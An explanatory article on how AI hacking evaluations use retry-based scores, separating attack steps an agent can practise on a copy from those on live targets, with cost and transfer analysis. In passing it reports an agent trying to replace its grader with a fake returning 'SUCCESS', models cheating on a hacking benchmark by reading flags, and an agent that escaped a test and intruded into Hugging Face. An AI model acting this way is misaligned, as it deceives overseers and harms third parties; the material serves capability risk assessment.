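# Offline versus live-target retries in AI-assisted hacking

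## What a retry-based hacking score measures

Before an AI model is released, its developer usually tests how well it can break into computer systems. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run these tests, as do specialist firms such as Irregular, which builds attack tests and runs them for AI developers. The results inform decisions about safeguards. For example, OpenAI ran a set of these tests on GPT-6 Astra, concluded that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and strengthened its protections against misuse as a result.

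Many AI hacking tests give the model several tries at each task and count the task as solved if any try works. How well this retry-based score reflects a real attacker's chance of success depends on whether the attacker can retry too. An attacker with a private copy of the software can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, while one working against a bank's running servers may get one try before an alarm goes off.

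### Targets, runs and attempts

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's own code or read a protected file. Finding the flaw is often less work than writing the exploit. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of hacking benchmarks, describes a stage between finding and exploiting a flaw called a proof of concept, which triggers the flaw (typically by crashing the program) but doesn't give the attacker anything useful.

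An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line. It picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, without a person guiding each step. A run is one complete test of an agent on a task. It begins from a fresh start and ends with success or at a set limit on time, actions or text produced. An attempt is one try at a particular step against a target, such as one password or one malformed file. A single run can contain many attempts, so even a score from single runs can include a lot of retrying. If an agent fails thirty times at a step, gets through on the thirty-first and then completes the task, the run counts as a success.

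The attacker may make these attempts against a local copy or a live target. A local copy is the target software or system rebuilt on the attacker's own machines, where the attacker can break and reset it without anyone noticing. A live target is a system that someone else is using. Any changes caused by a failed attempt persist, and the system's owner may react.

Testers mostly can't run an agent against other people's systems, so for attacks that span several machines they build a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI has used one range modelled on a corporate network, which takes 32 steps to attack, and another modelled on an industrial control system, which takes 7. A newer range, Zero Energy, appears in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and is an enterprise network with no deliberately planted way in. A range can look much like a live target from the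 inside, but the testers restore it after each run.

### From one run to many

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. The usual retry-based score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. To estimate it, a tester makes n runs of the task, where n is at least k, counts the c runs that succeeded, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

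C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs, ignoring order. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n − c runs that failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that k randomly picked runs all failed. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeded. For a benchmark with many tasks, the tester does this for each task and averages the results.

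Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 10. Its pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five of those ten runs, 21 (about 8%) contain only failures, so the same agent's pass@5 is about 92%. At pass@8 the estimate reaches 100%, because only seven runs failed and any eight must include a success.

Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true single-run success rate from about 7% to about 65% (a 95% confidence interval), which corresponds to a true pass@5 from about 29% to over 99%. The formula is unbiased, so its estimates would average out to the true value if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, but an estimate from one small sample can still be far off.

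The estimator comes from tests of code writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the pass@k metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and supplied the formula above. They had a model called Codex write short Python functions for 164 hand-made problems, with 200 samples per problem, and ran each function against unit tests, which automatically check that the code returns the right answers. They also warned that plugging the measured pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. In the example above, it gives 83% instead of 92%.

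Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is easy to defend in that setting because a wrong function fails its tests inside a sealed-off environment and the researchers throw it away. A bad sample does no harm beyond the computing time it takes, which a tester can report as the expected cost per success (the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded).

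Hacking tests adopted pass@k without a standard value of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in earlier evaluations: 3 for the benchmark Cybench, 12 in OpenAI's report on its o3 and o4-mini models, and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of k affects what the score measures. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), which applies pass@k to agents in general, treats a small k as a measure of how reliably an agent solves a task and a large k as a measure of whether it can solve the task at all.

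### Nine out of ten, or 59%

The two kinds of score give very different pictures of current results. CyScenarioBench is a private set of multi-stage attacks that Irregular derives from real incidents. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a simulated organisation with realistic applications, simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to what the agent does. The agent must plan a sequence of steps and recover from its mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%.

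Both numbers are correct. If each scenario counts equally in the average, the nine scenarios that GPT-6 Astra could solve must have an average success rate of about 66%, so about one run in three failed even on those. Reading "9 of 10" as "this attack works nine times in ten" is an easy but serious mistake.

The two scores also show different amounts of progress. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% on the same benchmark and, according to OpenAI, solved 6 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The newer model solved one and a half times as many scenarios at least once, but its average is more than twice as high. Retry-based scores level off near the maximum, so they can hide improvements in reliability, which would matter most to an attacker with a single chance.

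More runs can also raise an at-least-once count but never lower it, and Irregular's write-up doesn't give the number of runs per scenario. That number matters most for hard tasks. If an agent solves a scenario in 10% of runs, the scenario has about a 41% chance of being counted as solved after 5 runs and an 88% chance after 20.

A reader also can't calculate pass@k from an average score. For example, an agent might average 50% on two benchmarks. If each attempt at any task on the first benchmark has an independent 50% chance of success, pass@5 is about 97%. If the agent always solves half the tasks on the second and never solves the rest, pass@k stays at 50% for any number of attempts. Retries help with tasks that an agent solves sometimes, so a reader needs the results for each task to know how much retries could help.

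### What pass@k takes for granted

The arithmetic holds only if every try starts from the same state. Ensuring this in a test takes deliberate work, most obviously when the target is a physical device. *PLCBench* (2026) tests attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, and each run can change values that persist in the controller. Without a verified reset, the paper notes, the starting condition of one run would depend on what the previous agent did. The test system therefore restores the controller and the simulated process, reads the values back to confirm the restoration, and does not start the run if the check fails. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark on real phones, databases and other current products, also has repeatable resets so that every run begins from the same configuration. An attacker can reset a local copy between tries,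 but no one resets a live target for the attacker.

For tries to be independent, a failure must also leave the next try's chance of success unchanged. In practice, a failure can raise or lower that chance. Most obviously, it lowers it when a login page locks the account after too many wrong passwords, or a firewall blocks the address that sent a suspicious request. Simulated defences don't necessarily capture this effect. The monitoring tools in CyScenarioBench can hinder an agent within a run, but if the next run starts afresh, it isn't affected. The at-least-once count also treats a run that set off every alarm the same as one that failed without setting any off. In FrontierCyber, Irregular says the benchmark can add "detection pressure" to its challenges, which requires the agent to reach the goal without setting off specified alerts or rate limits.

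Learning between runs also breaks independence, but in the opposite direction. In the standard set-up, the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, whereas real attackers learn from their errors. Wei and colleagues tested a limited form of this learning on 36 tasks from a student hacking competition. They let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed run, and it solved more tasks than plain repetition did for the same number of tries. They note that the standard estimator no longer applies because the runs aren't independent. Pass@k may well be too low for an attacker who can practise in private.

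The remaining condition is that a person or program recognises a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples "picked by an oracle" that knows the unit tests in advance. In their experiments, a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose one by the model's confidence, without running the tests. Most of the gain from the extra samples therefore came from being able to check them.

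The equivalent for an attacker is verified best-of-k, in which a program checks the outputs of k runs so that the attacker knows which one works before using it. Hacking is well suited to this method. Benchmarks usually hide a secret string, called a flag, where only a working exploit can reach it. An attacker with a local copy of the target can do much the same by checking whether the exploit opened the intended file or ran the intended code. Wei and colleagues even say that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers".

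A retry-based hacking score can count cheating as success. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a hacking benchmark and found that, when the models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. Retries make the problem worse because one false pass is enough to mark a task as solved. If 5% of runs produce a false pass, ten runs will produce at least one about 40% of the time. These passes are no use to an attacker, since a system that hasn't been broken into has no published solution.

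Wei and colleagues allow any number of runs where the attacker can reset or duplicate the target, as with a program file on the attacker's own disk. Where the target retains traces of earlier attempts, they set k to 1 and score the attacker on pass@1. This is a sound warning against careless use of pass@k, but it is probably too strict as a rule for live systems in general. Many failures on a live system have no consequences for the attacker, and an attack can include long stretches of work that never touch the live system. Some cases fall between unlimited retries and a single attempt because only some failures end the attack, and the formula needs another term to cover them. To judge a retry-based score, a reader has to know when a real attacker can start again from the same state, fail without consequences and recognise a success before relying on it.

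## Which steps of an attack can be practised on a copy

An attacker might spend a month writing an exploit in private and then use it on the victim's server in a few seconds. A single score for the whole attack doesn't separate the private work from the live work, so a reader first has to split the attack into steps an attacker can solve privately and steps they must solve on the live target.

### Heelan's argument about search

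The security researcher Sean Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) that we should prepare for many parts of hacking to become "industrialised". He means that a group's capacity to do them will depend on how many tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for) it can process, rather than on how many hackers it employs.

An agent can do a task this way if it can both search for a solution and check it without human help. The search requires suitable tools, somewhere to try out ideas, and a model good enough to learn from the results, so that using more tokens extends the search. The check must be fast and accurate. Exploit writing meets both conditions because the software is easy to set up and a test can show whether an exploit does something the software should have prevented. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the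 new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, makes a similar point about feedback: in 2025, models that only read code mostly produced invalid bug reports, whereas newer agents run their ideas in a working environment and improve them.

Heelan then suggests, more tentatively, that it also matters whether the agent can search offline and use the solution afterwards. If it can, a failed idea only uses up tokens. If it has to search in the real environment, some wrong actions end the search for good because defenders notice and remove the intruder, and the whole operation may be lost. He puts four kinds of work in this second group: getting into a system with an exploit (initial access), moving between machines on the same network (lateral movement), keeping access, and copying out data. An attacker can prepare for all of these but can't finish the search in advance.

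Heelan says that industrialising the live tasks "may be more difficult" and that his own experiments provide less information about them, but he doesn't say that agents are bad at them. An agent that finds an exploit after fifty million tokens of trial and error has shown that it can search well, but this is little evidence of how it would do where a wrong action gets it thrown out.

### The QuickJS experiment

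Heelan's evidence for the offline half comes from QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found a zero-day in it, a flaw its developers didn't yet know about. Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a report of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and asked them to write working exploits. No exploit for the flaw had been published for them to copy.

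Heelan made the task harder in stages by switching on more of the protections that modern systems use against such exploits. In some scenarios the exploit had to open a command shell, and in others it had to write a file or connect back to a server the attacker controlled. Other constraints were an unknown starting state for the program's memory and a ban on fixed memory positions. He gave the agents no hints about how to get past particular protections. Each model usually got ten runs per scenario, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

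The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios and solved most of the challenges in under an hour. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario, and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. According to Heelan's technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, which lists seven configurations instead of six, Opus 4.5 failed one of those two in all ten runs. Heelan never tried Opus 4.5 on the other, the hardest in the set, because it had struggled with similar tasks and he wanted to concentrate his budget on GPT-5.2.

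In that hardest task, the exploit had to write a given text to a file with all the protections on, inside a sandbox that blocked new programs, and with QuickJS's own file functions removed. One of four GPT-5.2 runs succeeded, after 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but all four together cost about $150, which is the better estimate of the expected cost per success. One in four is a poor estimate of pass@1 because Heelan stopped the experiment once any run had succeeded, and the other three might have succeeded later.

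The automatic checker was important. When the goal was to open a shell, a script ran the exploit and then sent a shell command to connect to a waiting port. QuickJS couldn't make network connections on its own, so a connection proved that the exploit had worked. The agent could use the checker during its search, and Heelan could run it again on the final answer. He writes that without such a tool, agents on hard tasks return many false positives.

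One checker enforced the ban on fixed memory positions by having Opus 4.5 read the exploit and judge whether it complied. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that called Opus 4.5 with a fake that always returned "SUCCESS". An attacker who relies on verified best-of-k needs a checker that the agent can't fool, and such a checker is easier to build for testing whether a shell opened than for a matter of judgement.

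Heelan cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the protections instead of breaking them in a new and general way. He also says that ten runs are too few to rank the two models. heise online's *AI and Security*, a press account of the experiment, points out that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to spend a thousand times the $50, or $50,000. At the full $150, the total would be $150,000, which such a gang could probably still afford.

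Researchers have since run the same kind of offline test on harder software. Epoch AI describes ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 already-patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the default protections on. On another benchmark, *ExploitGym*, models still succeeded at a non-trivial rate when widely used defences were enabled. In *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, a first-hand account from the security company Hacktron, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, over 22 sessions, before it found a chain that worked. A person had to keep steering it, so this wasn't the unassisted search that Heelan describes. All 27 were harmless failures, meaning that each left the attacker free to try again on the same terms. On a live target, any of them might have been a terminal failure, one that ends the attack.

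### Four questions for sorting a step

A step is offline if the attacker can solve it completely on a local copy, and live if they have to solve it on the target. Many steps are mixed, meaning the attacker can practise only part of the step on a copy. Four questions are enough to classify most steps.

To practise any step of an attack on a copy, the attacker must first be able to obtain the software. Anyone can download an open-source program, and most commercial products and devices are for sale. Attackers usually can't obtain software that runs only on its owner's servers.

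Having the software may not be enough if the attacker doesn't know how the target has configured it. Many of the exploits in Heelan's experiment relied on fixed memory positions, which are correct only for one exact build of the software. An attacker who compiles their own version may get different positions, and the exploit may then fail on the target. Heelan therefore set one task twice against the same program, once with fixed positions allowed and once without. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both solved the easier version. Only GPT-5.2 solved the harder one, with exploits of 350 to over 500 lines, while Opus 4.5 failed it ten times. Not knowing the target's exact build can therefore stop an attacker from solving a task they could otherwise solve, even though all the work still takes place offline.

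A step may also depend on secrets, users or state that exist only at the target. On a simulated network that Anthropic used to compare its models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, working with a custom toolkit, found 48 sets of login details on a web server and used them to reach 48 databases. A copy built from the outside would have the same kind of server but not those login details. An attacker can practise the search on a copy, but has to find the real login details on the real machine. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests, the attacking agent also has to gather this kind of information from inside, because it starts with the address of an entry point but no internal map or login details.

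Finally, whether a step is live or offline also depends on whether the attacker can check for success without touching the target. Guessing a password at a login page is live, because only the target can confirm a guess, and its owner can count the wrong ones. Guessing is offline if the attacker has already copied a file of scrambled passwords, because they can test guesses against the file on their own machine for as long as they like.

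An attacker can practise a step entirely offline only if they have or can rebuild everything it depends on and can check the result privately. Otherwise, at least part of the step has to run against someone else's live system, which determines the consequences of a failure.

### Sorting a hypothetical intrusion

Benchmarks often divide attacks into stages that are too broad to separate offline work from live work. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, uses reconnaissance (finding out what the target exposes), web exploitation (getting in), post-exploitation (spreading through the internal network) and reporting. Web exploitation can include both finding a flaw, which an attacker may be able to do on a copy, and using it to get into the real target, which has to be done live.

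Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a company whose staff connect from home through a commercial gateway, a device that anyone can buy. We might group the steps of the attack as follows.

| Step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which gateway and version the company uses | Live | Public information may help, but only the company's system can confirm it |
| Find a flaw in the gateway | Offline | The attacker can buy the same product and test it |
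| Write an exploit for the flaw | Offline | A program can check it against the purchased copy |
| Use the exploit on the company's gateway | Live | The real device may differ from the copy, and its owner may react |
| Gain administrator rights on the first machine | Mixed | The operating system is widely available, but its settings are visible only from inside |
| Recover passwords from a copied file | Offline | The attacker can check guesses against the file |
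| Move to the database server | Live | The route depends on the company's network, accounts and monitoring |
| Find and copy the records | Mixed | The attacker can practise with the database software, but not with the company's data or access rules |

Some offline steps come after live ones. The attacker needs information from the live target before buying the right gateway, and can recover passwords only after getting inside and copying the file. An intrusion can alternate between offline and live work several times, and a failed live step can prevent the offline work that would have followed.

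The table also shows how much of an attack a given score covers. A benchmark for exploit writing, like Heelan's, tests the third row. Its retry-based score may be a fair measure of that row, but it doesn't directly measure the other seven. A cyber range can cover most of the rows in one test, but because the testers restore it after each run, a pass@k score from it allows retries without penalty in the live rows as well as the offline ones. Applying Wei and colleagues' single-attempt rule to the whole table would make the opposite mistake by disallowing retries in the offline rows.

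### Exploits built offline but used live

Exploits are hard to classify because they involve both offline and live work. Heelan calls exploit development the ideal case for industrialisation, yet lists initial access via exploitation among the tasks that need the real environment. The two statements are compatible if writing an exploit and using it count as separate steps. An agent can spend weeks on failed attempts against a copy and still have an exploit that works there before it tries one on the target.

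A high pass@k at exploit writing therefore means that the attacker will probably have an exploit to use. The chance of getting in also depends on the transfer rate, the share of exploits proven on a copy that also work on the live target. If the attacker owns an identical device with identical settings, the chance of getting in may be close to the chance of having an exploit. If the attacker had to guess the target's software version, the exploit may fail on the live target, but the benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

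### Services that nobody outside can copy

Hosted services, such as web-based email or storage, are also hard to copy because they run on the provider's machines and an outsider typically sees only what the service sends back. An attacker can practise on any open-source components the service contains. But how the provider has connected and configured them is usually private, so even the search for a flaw may have to take place on the live system.

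An attacker can still make a long search on a live target. In July 2026 an AI agent that had escaped from an internal OpenAI test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Most of them achieved nothing, but they didn't end the intrusion either. They did leave evidence, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring eventually linked enough suspicious signals to expose the intruder.

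Heelan is right that some live actions end the search, but the incident suggests that these can be a small share of the failures, at least against some defenders. Every step against a hosted service is live, but the attacker can still get more than one try.

### How far steps can move offline

The argument's weakest point is that the line between offline and live steps can move. Two of the four questions concern what the attacker knows and owns, and both can change during an attack. Better reconnaissance reveals versions and settings, which let an attacker build a closer replica and practise steps that would otherwise require the live target. One of the flaws the agent used at Hugging Face exposed source code from the program it was attacking, so a hosted service can leak part of what an outsider needs to build a copy.

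AI is also making replicas cheaper. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built a system of agents that starts from a public record of a known vulnerability, gathers the relevant material, rebuilds the vulnerable software and produces an exploit that a program can check. It succeeded for 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published in 2024 and 2025 (about 51%), at an average cost of $2.77 each. They built it to create research datasets, but if rebuilding the software costs a few dollars, the effort of setting up a copy is no longer much of a reason to classify a step as needing the live target.

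But each replica in that work reproduces only one vulnerable piece of software, and rebuilding a company's network is a much bigger job. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real web vulnerabilities. They did well on flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed when the target needed several components working together and a login. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this is better evidence of what makes reproduction difficult than of what today's agents can't do.

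However good a replica is, it doesn't contain the target's real passwords or reproduce its security team's actual reactions. An attacker can fill the copy with invented passwords and simulated employees, and rehearsing against them may well help. The copy can also go out of date when the company installs an update. Making a better copy takes reconnaissance, some of which happens on the live target. Moving a step offline can therefore replace many risky attempts late in the attack with some extra live work early on, which is often worthwhile for the attacker.

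The sorting therefore depends on a stated assumption about what the attacker knows. In the hypothetical intrusion, gaining administrator rights is mixed for an outsider, but it could be almost entirely offline for a former employee who remembers exactly how the company sets up its machines.

Live steps could also become easier for AI agents without a copy, if models become good enough to avoid fatal mistakes. Heelan suggests watching a legitimate job with the same difficulty, that of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. An agent doing this work can't try things at random either, because it can't undo a mistake like deleting the main database. He argues that if companies start to sell agents that do this job successfully with general-purpose models, the same models are more likely to be able to handle work inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of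 no company that had fully automated the job. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a reliability agent has the owner's permission and documentation, and nobody is trying to remove it.

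## What retries on a copy cost and whether the result carries over

A failed run on the offline steps of an attack uses up only the attacker's money and time. A low pass@1 is therefore little reassurance, because an attacker who can pay for a hundred runs needs only one to work. But the attacker may be unable to tell which run worked, or the exploit may work on the copy but fail on the real system.

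### From a success rate to a price

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that testers should publish the expected cost per success next to the success rate. An equivalent formula for it is

expected cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

Irregular gives two examples, both from a state-of-the-art model on its own challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
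|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

At $3.81 a run, an attacker can afford the roughly 59 runs that the first task takes on average, even though the success rates alone could make the model look barely capable of either task.

Successful runs cost less than average because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, whereas a failing agent continues until it hits the step limit. That limit was 100 steps in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second, which partly explains why the second cost so much more per run. An attacker can't budget around the $2.87 or the $7.15 because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed.

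The expected cost is also an average. If runs are independent, an attacker who pays for 59 runs of the first challenge has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 135 runs (roughly $510) for the first challenge and 55 runs (about $2,200) for the second.

The expected cost is very uncertain when success rates are this low. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of 4.16%. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

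The tester's limit on each run also affects the price. Again assuming one success in 24, an attacker who gave up on every run after $10 would still have succeeded, for at most $240. Nobody could have picked that limit beforehand, but an attacker who makes hundreds of runs can learn when to give up on one. Irregular suggests basing the limit on what the relevant attackers could afford instead of on a fixed number of steps.

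If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated directly. Irregular asks testers to state what they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. This spending also gives a lower bound on the cost. By a standard rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the money spent. Failures costing $10,000 therefore suggest a cost per success above about $3,300, while failures costing $2 suggest only that it's above about 67 cents.

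These prices go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that successful solutions from GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as those from GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Irregular recommends either repeating tests regularly or reporting token counts as well as dollars. It also recommends leaving a margin for attackers whose tools are better than the tester's.

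Irregular also proposes treating a task as practically solved even at a low success rate, as long as the price is manageable. This seems right for offline steps, and Irregular makes an exception for attackers who can't risk detection. But its second example includes lateral movement, which in most intrusions happens on the live target, and an attacker inside a real company can't get another 23 failed attempts just by paying $40 for each.

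### A thousand runs over OpenBSD

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger offline search. They work at Anthropic, which first released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in April 2026. One of their targets was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

Each run took place in a container, an isolated environment that held the software and its source code and had no internet access. The researchers essentially prompted the model to find a security vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned different files to different agents, starting with the most promising. Another agent reviewed the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

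A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

The expected cost per success was close to $20,000 if success means finding a flaw as serious as the worst one, and a few hundred dollars if any finding counts. The first figure is based on a single success, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The agents worked on different files, so the search was closer to a large set of different tasks with a few tries at each than to a pass@k with k equal to 1,000. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often a second search would find the same flaw.

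Finding a flaw doesn't necessarily give the attacker a useful exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws, including a 16-year-old one that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit. In the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand scans, the model couldn't exploit any of them remotely, because the kernel has several layers of protection. The model did write exploits that gave full control of the machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it.

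Retries don't help with a task the model can't do at all, but such tasks are hard for a tester to identify. The tester has to spend a lot of money on retries to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.01%.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how well models could write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, giving each model three runs per flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 program for 18 of the flaws, at an average of about $204 per run. All 123 runs would cost about $25,000 at that rate. For a typical solved flaw, two of the three runs succeeded, which suggests about 36 successes at roughly $700 each. Costs differed widely between flaws. On one, all three runs succeeded, at a median cost of $43.

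### What else a small budget can buy

An attacker can spend some of the budget on improvements other than repeating the same run. Wei and colleagues compared repeated sampling with four of these: longer runs, rewritten prompts, further training and a redesigned workflow. They allowed eight hours on an H100, an AI data-centre processor, at a cost of under $36. Their agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, started with an average pass@1 (success rate on a single attempt) of 58% on the 36 test tasks. The best use of the budget raised performance to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

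Part of this gain comes from comparing a pass@k score with a pass@1 baseline. That comparison is reasonable for an attacker who can retry, but it doesn't mean a single run became 40% more likely to succeed. The tasks were meant for students, and the model is far behind today's best. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cheap improvements exist than of how much they would help a current agent.

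Repeated sampling and longer runs both had diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues note that the gains from repetition often follow a curve of the form

pass@k ≈ exp(−A·k^(−b))

where A and b are positive constants that depend on the model and tasks. For example, with a pass@1 of 58% and b equal to 0.5, four runs would give about 76%, sixteen about 87% and sixty-four about 93%. Each fourfold increase in spending buys less than the one before. Longer runs had a different problem, since the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

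The training experiment shows that pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. The researchers trained the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks. Five passes through this data improved its results on the test tasks at every k they tried. Ten passes gave a higher pass@1 on the practice tasks but lower pass@k at larger values of k, because the model's answers had become less varied. Varied answers help an attacker who can retry, but an attacker with only one chance would accept less variety for a better first try.

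Offline practice can therefore help with live steps too. Wei and colleagues allow one run where the target's state persists, but the attacker can prepare for it by studying the target, building practice tasks that resemble it, and training the model or improving its workflow on those tasks. In the experiments, training the model and improving its workflow both raised pass@1, but they took much more compute than rewriting a prompt between failed runs, which usually requires a target the attacker can reset. With a small compute budget, then, most of the danger lies in steps that allow retries, but a larger budget can also improve the single live attempt.

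Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of runs until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. If the score is still rising steeply at three runs, pass@3 understates what an offline attacker could do for a little more money.

### Picking out the exploit that works

These prices assume that the attacker can recognise a successful run. Suppose an attacker has 59 candidate exploits, one of which works. With a reliable checker, they can find the working exploit on the copy and use it once on the target. Without a checker, they have to try the candidates on the live target, where an average of 29 will fail before one works. The candidates cost the same to produce in both cases.

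Many real checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker accepts every working exploit but also accepts a fraction f of the failures. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted candidates that really work is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and half of all attempts work, about 95% of the accepted candidates work. If only 1.7% of attempts work, that falls to about 26% with the same checker. Getting back to 95% would require a checker that wrongly accepts only about one failure in a thousand, so hard tasks need much better checkers than easy ones. Extra runs don't help, because they add working exploits and false ones in the same proportion.

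Some flaws have checkers of this quality. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them reliably while the program runs. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page may let in the wrong person without the program doing anything that an automatic tool would recognise as forbidden, and Carlini and colleagues say they don't have a near-perfect check for such reports. Wei and colleagues' view that hacking tasks come with perfect verifiers is therefore too strong for finding flaws, though an attacker who turns a logic flaw into an exploit can still see whether it gets them into the copy.

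A checker also has to test for the attacker's goal. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error, but an attacker who wants to run their own code needs a checker that confirms the code ran. Some benchmarks are stricter than an attacker would be. *ExploitGym* counts a success only if the agent captures the flag using the flaw it was assigned. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 but got credit for 120. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the higher counts may be a better guide to danger, provided the other flaws also exist on the real target. Many of them may not, since the benchmark uses old versions of software.

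### When the copy and the target differ

A verified exploit still has to transfer to the live target. For the step as a whole,

chance of having an exploit that works on the target = chance of a verified exploit × transfer rate

More runs on the same copy mainly raise the chance of finding an exploit that works on that copy. Suppose the target runs one of two equally likely versions of a program, and an exploit for one version always fails on the other. If an attacker has a copy of only one version, the transfer rate is 50%. Building five exploits on that copy still leaves a 50% chance that at least one works on the target, because all five fail together if the copy is the wrong version. Treating the five as independent would wrongly give 97%. The attacker would do better to build a copy of the other version than to do more runs on the first.

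Settings can matter as much as versions. *ExploitGym* notes that changing the Linux kernel's version or configuration can alter its behaviour so much that each build needs its own exploit. Irregular says that installing one app or enabling one service can create or remove a way into a system. The contents of memory also change each time a program starts, so an exploit that succeeds once on the copy can fail the next time, even on the same build.

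The target may also have protections that the copy lacks. *ExploitGym* first ran its agents with standard protections off, then re-ran the solved tasks with them on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes on V8 but only 25 of 107 on ordinary programs.

These figures only approximate transfer rates. The agents could write new exploits for the protected systems, so the old ones would probably have done worse if reused unchanged. But each agent got only one run per task, and some of the re-runs would probably have failed even with the protections still off. The results do show that a score from unprotected software can be several times too high for protected targets.

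Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids much of this problem by testing agents on real products, without planting flaws or telling the agents where to look. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty beforehand, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

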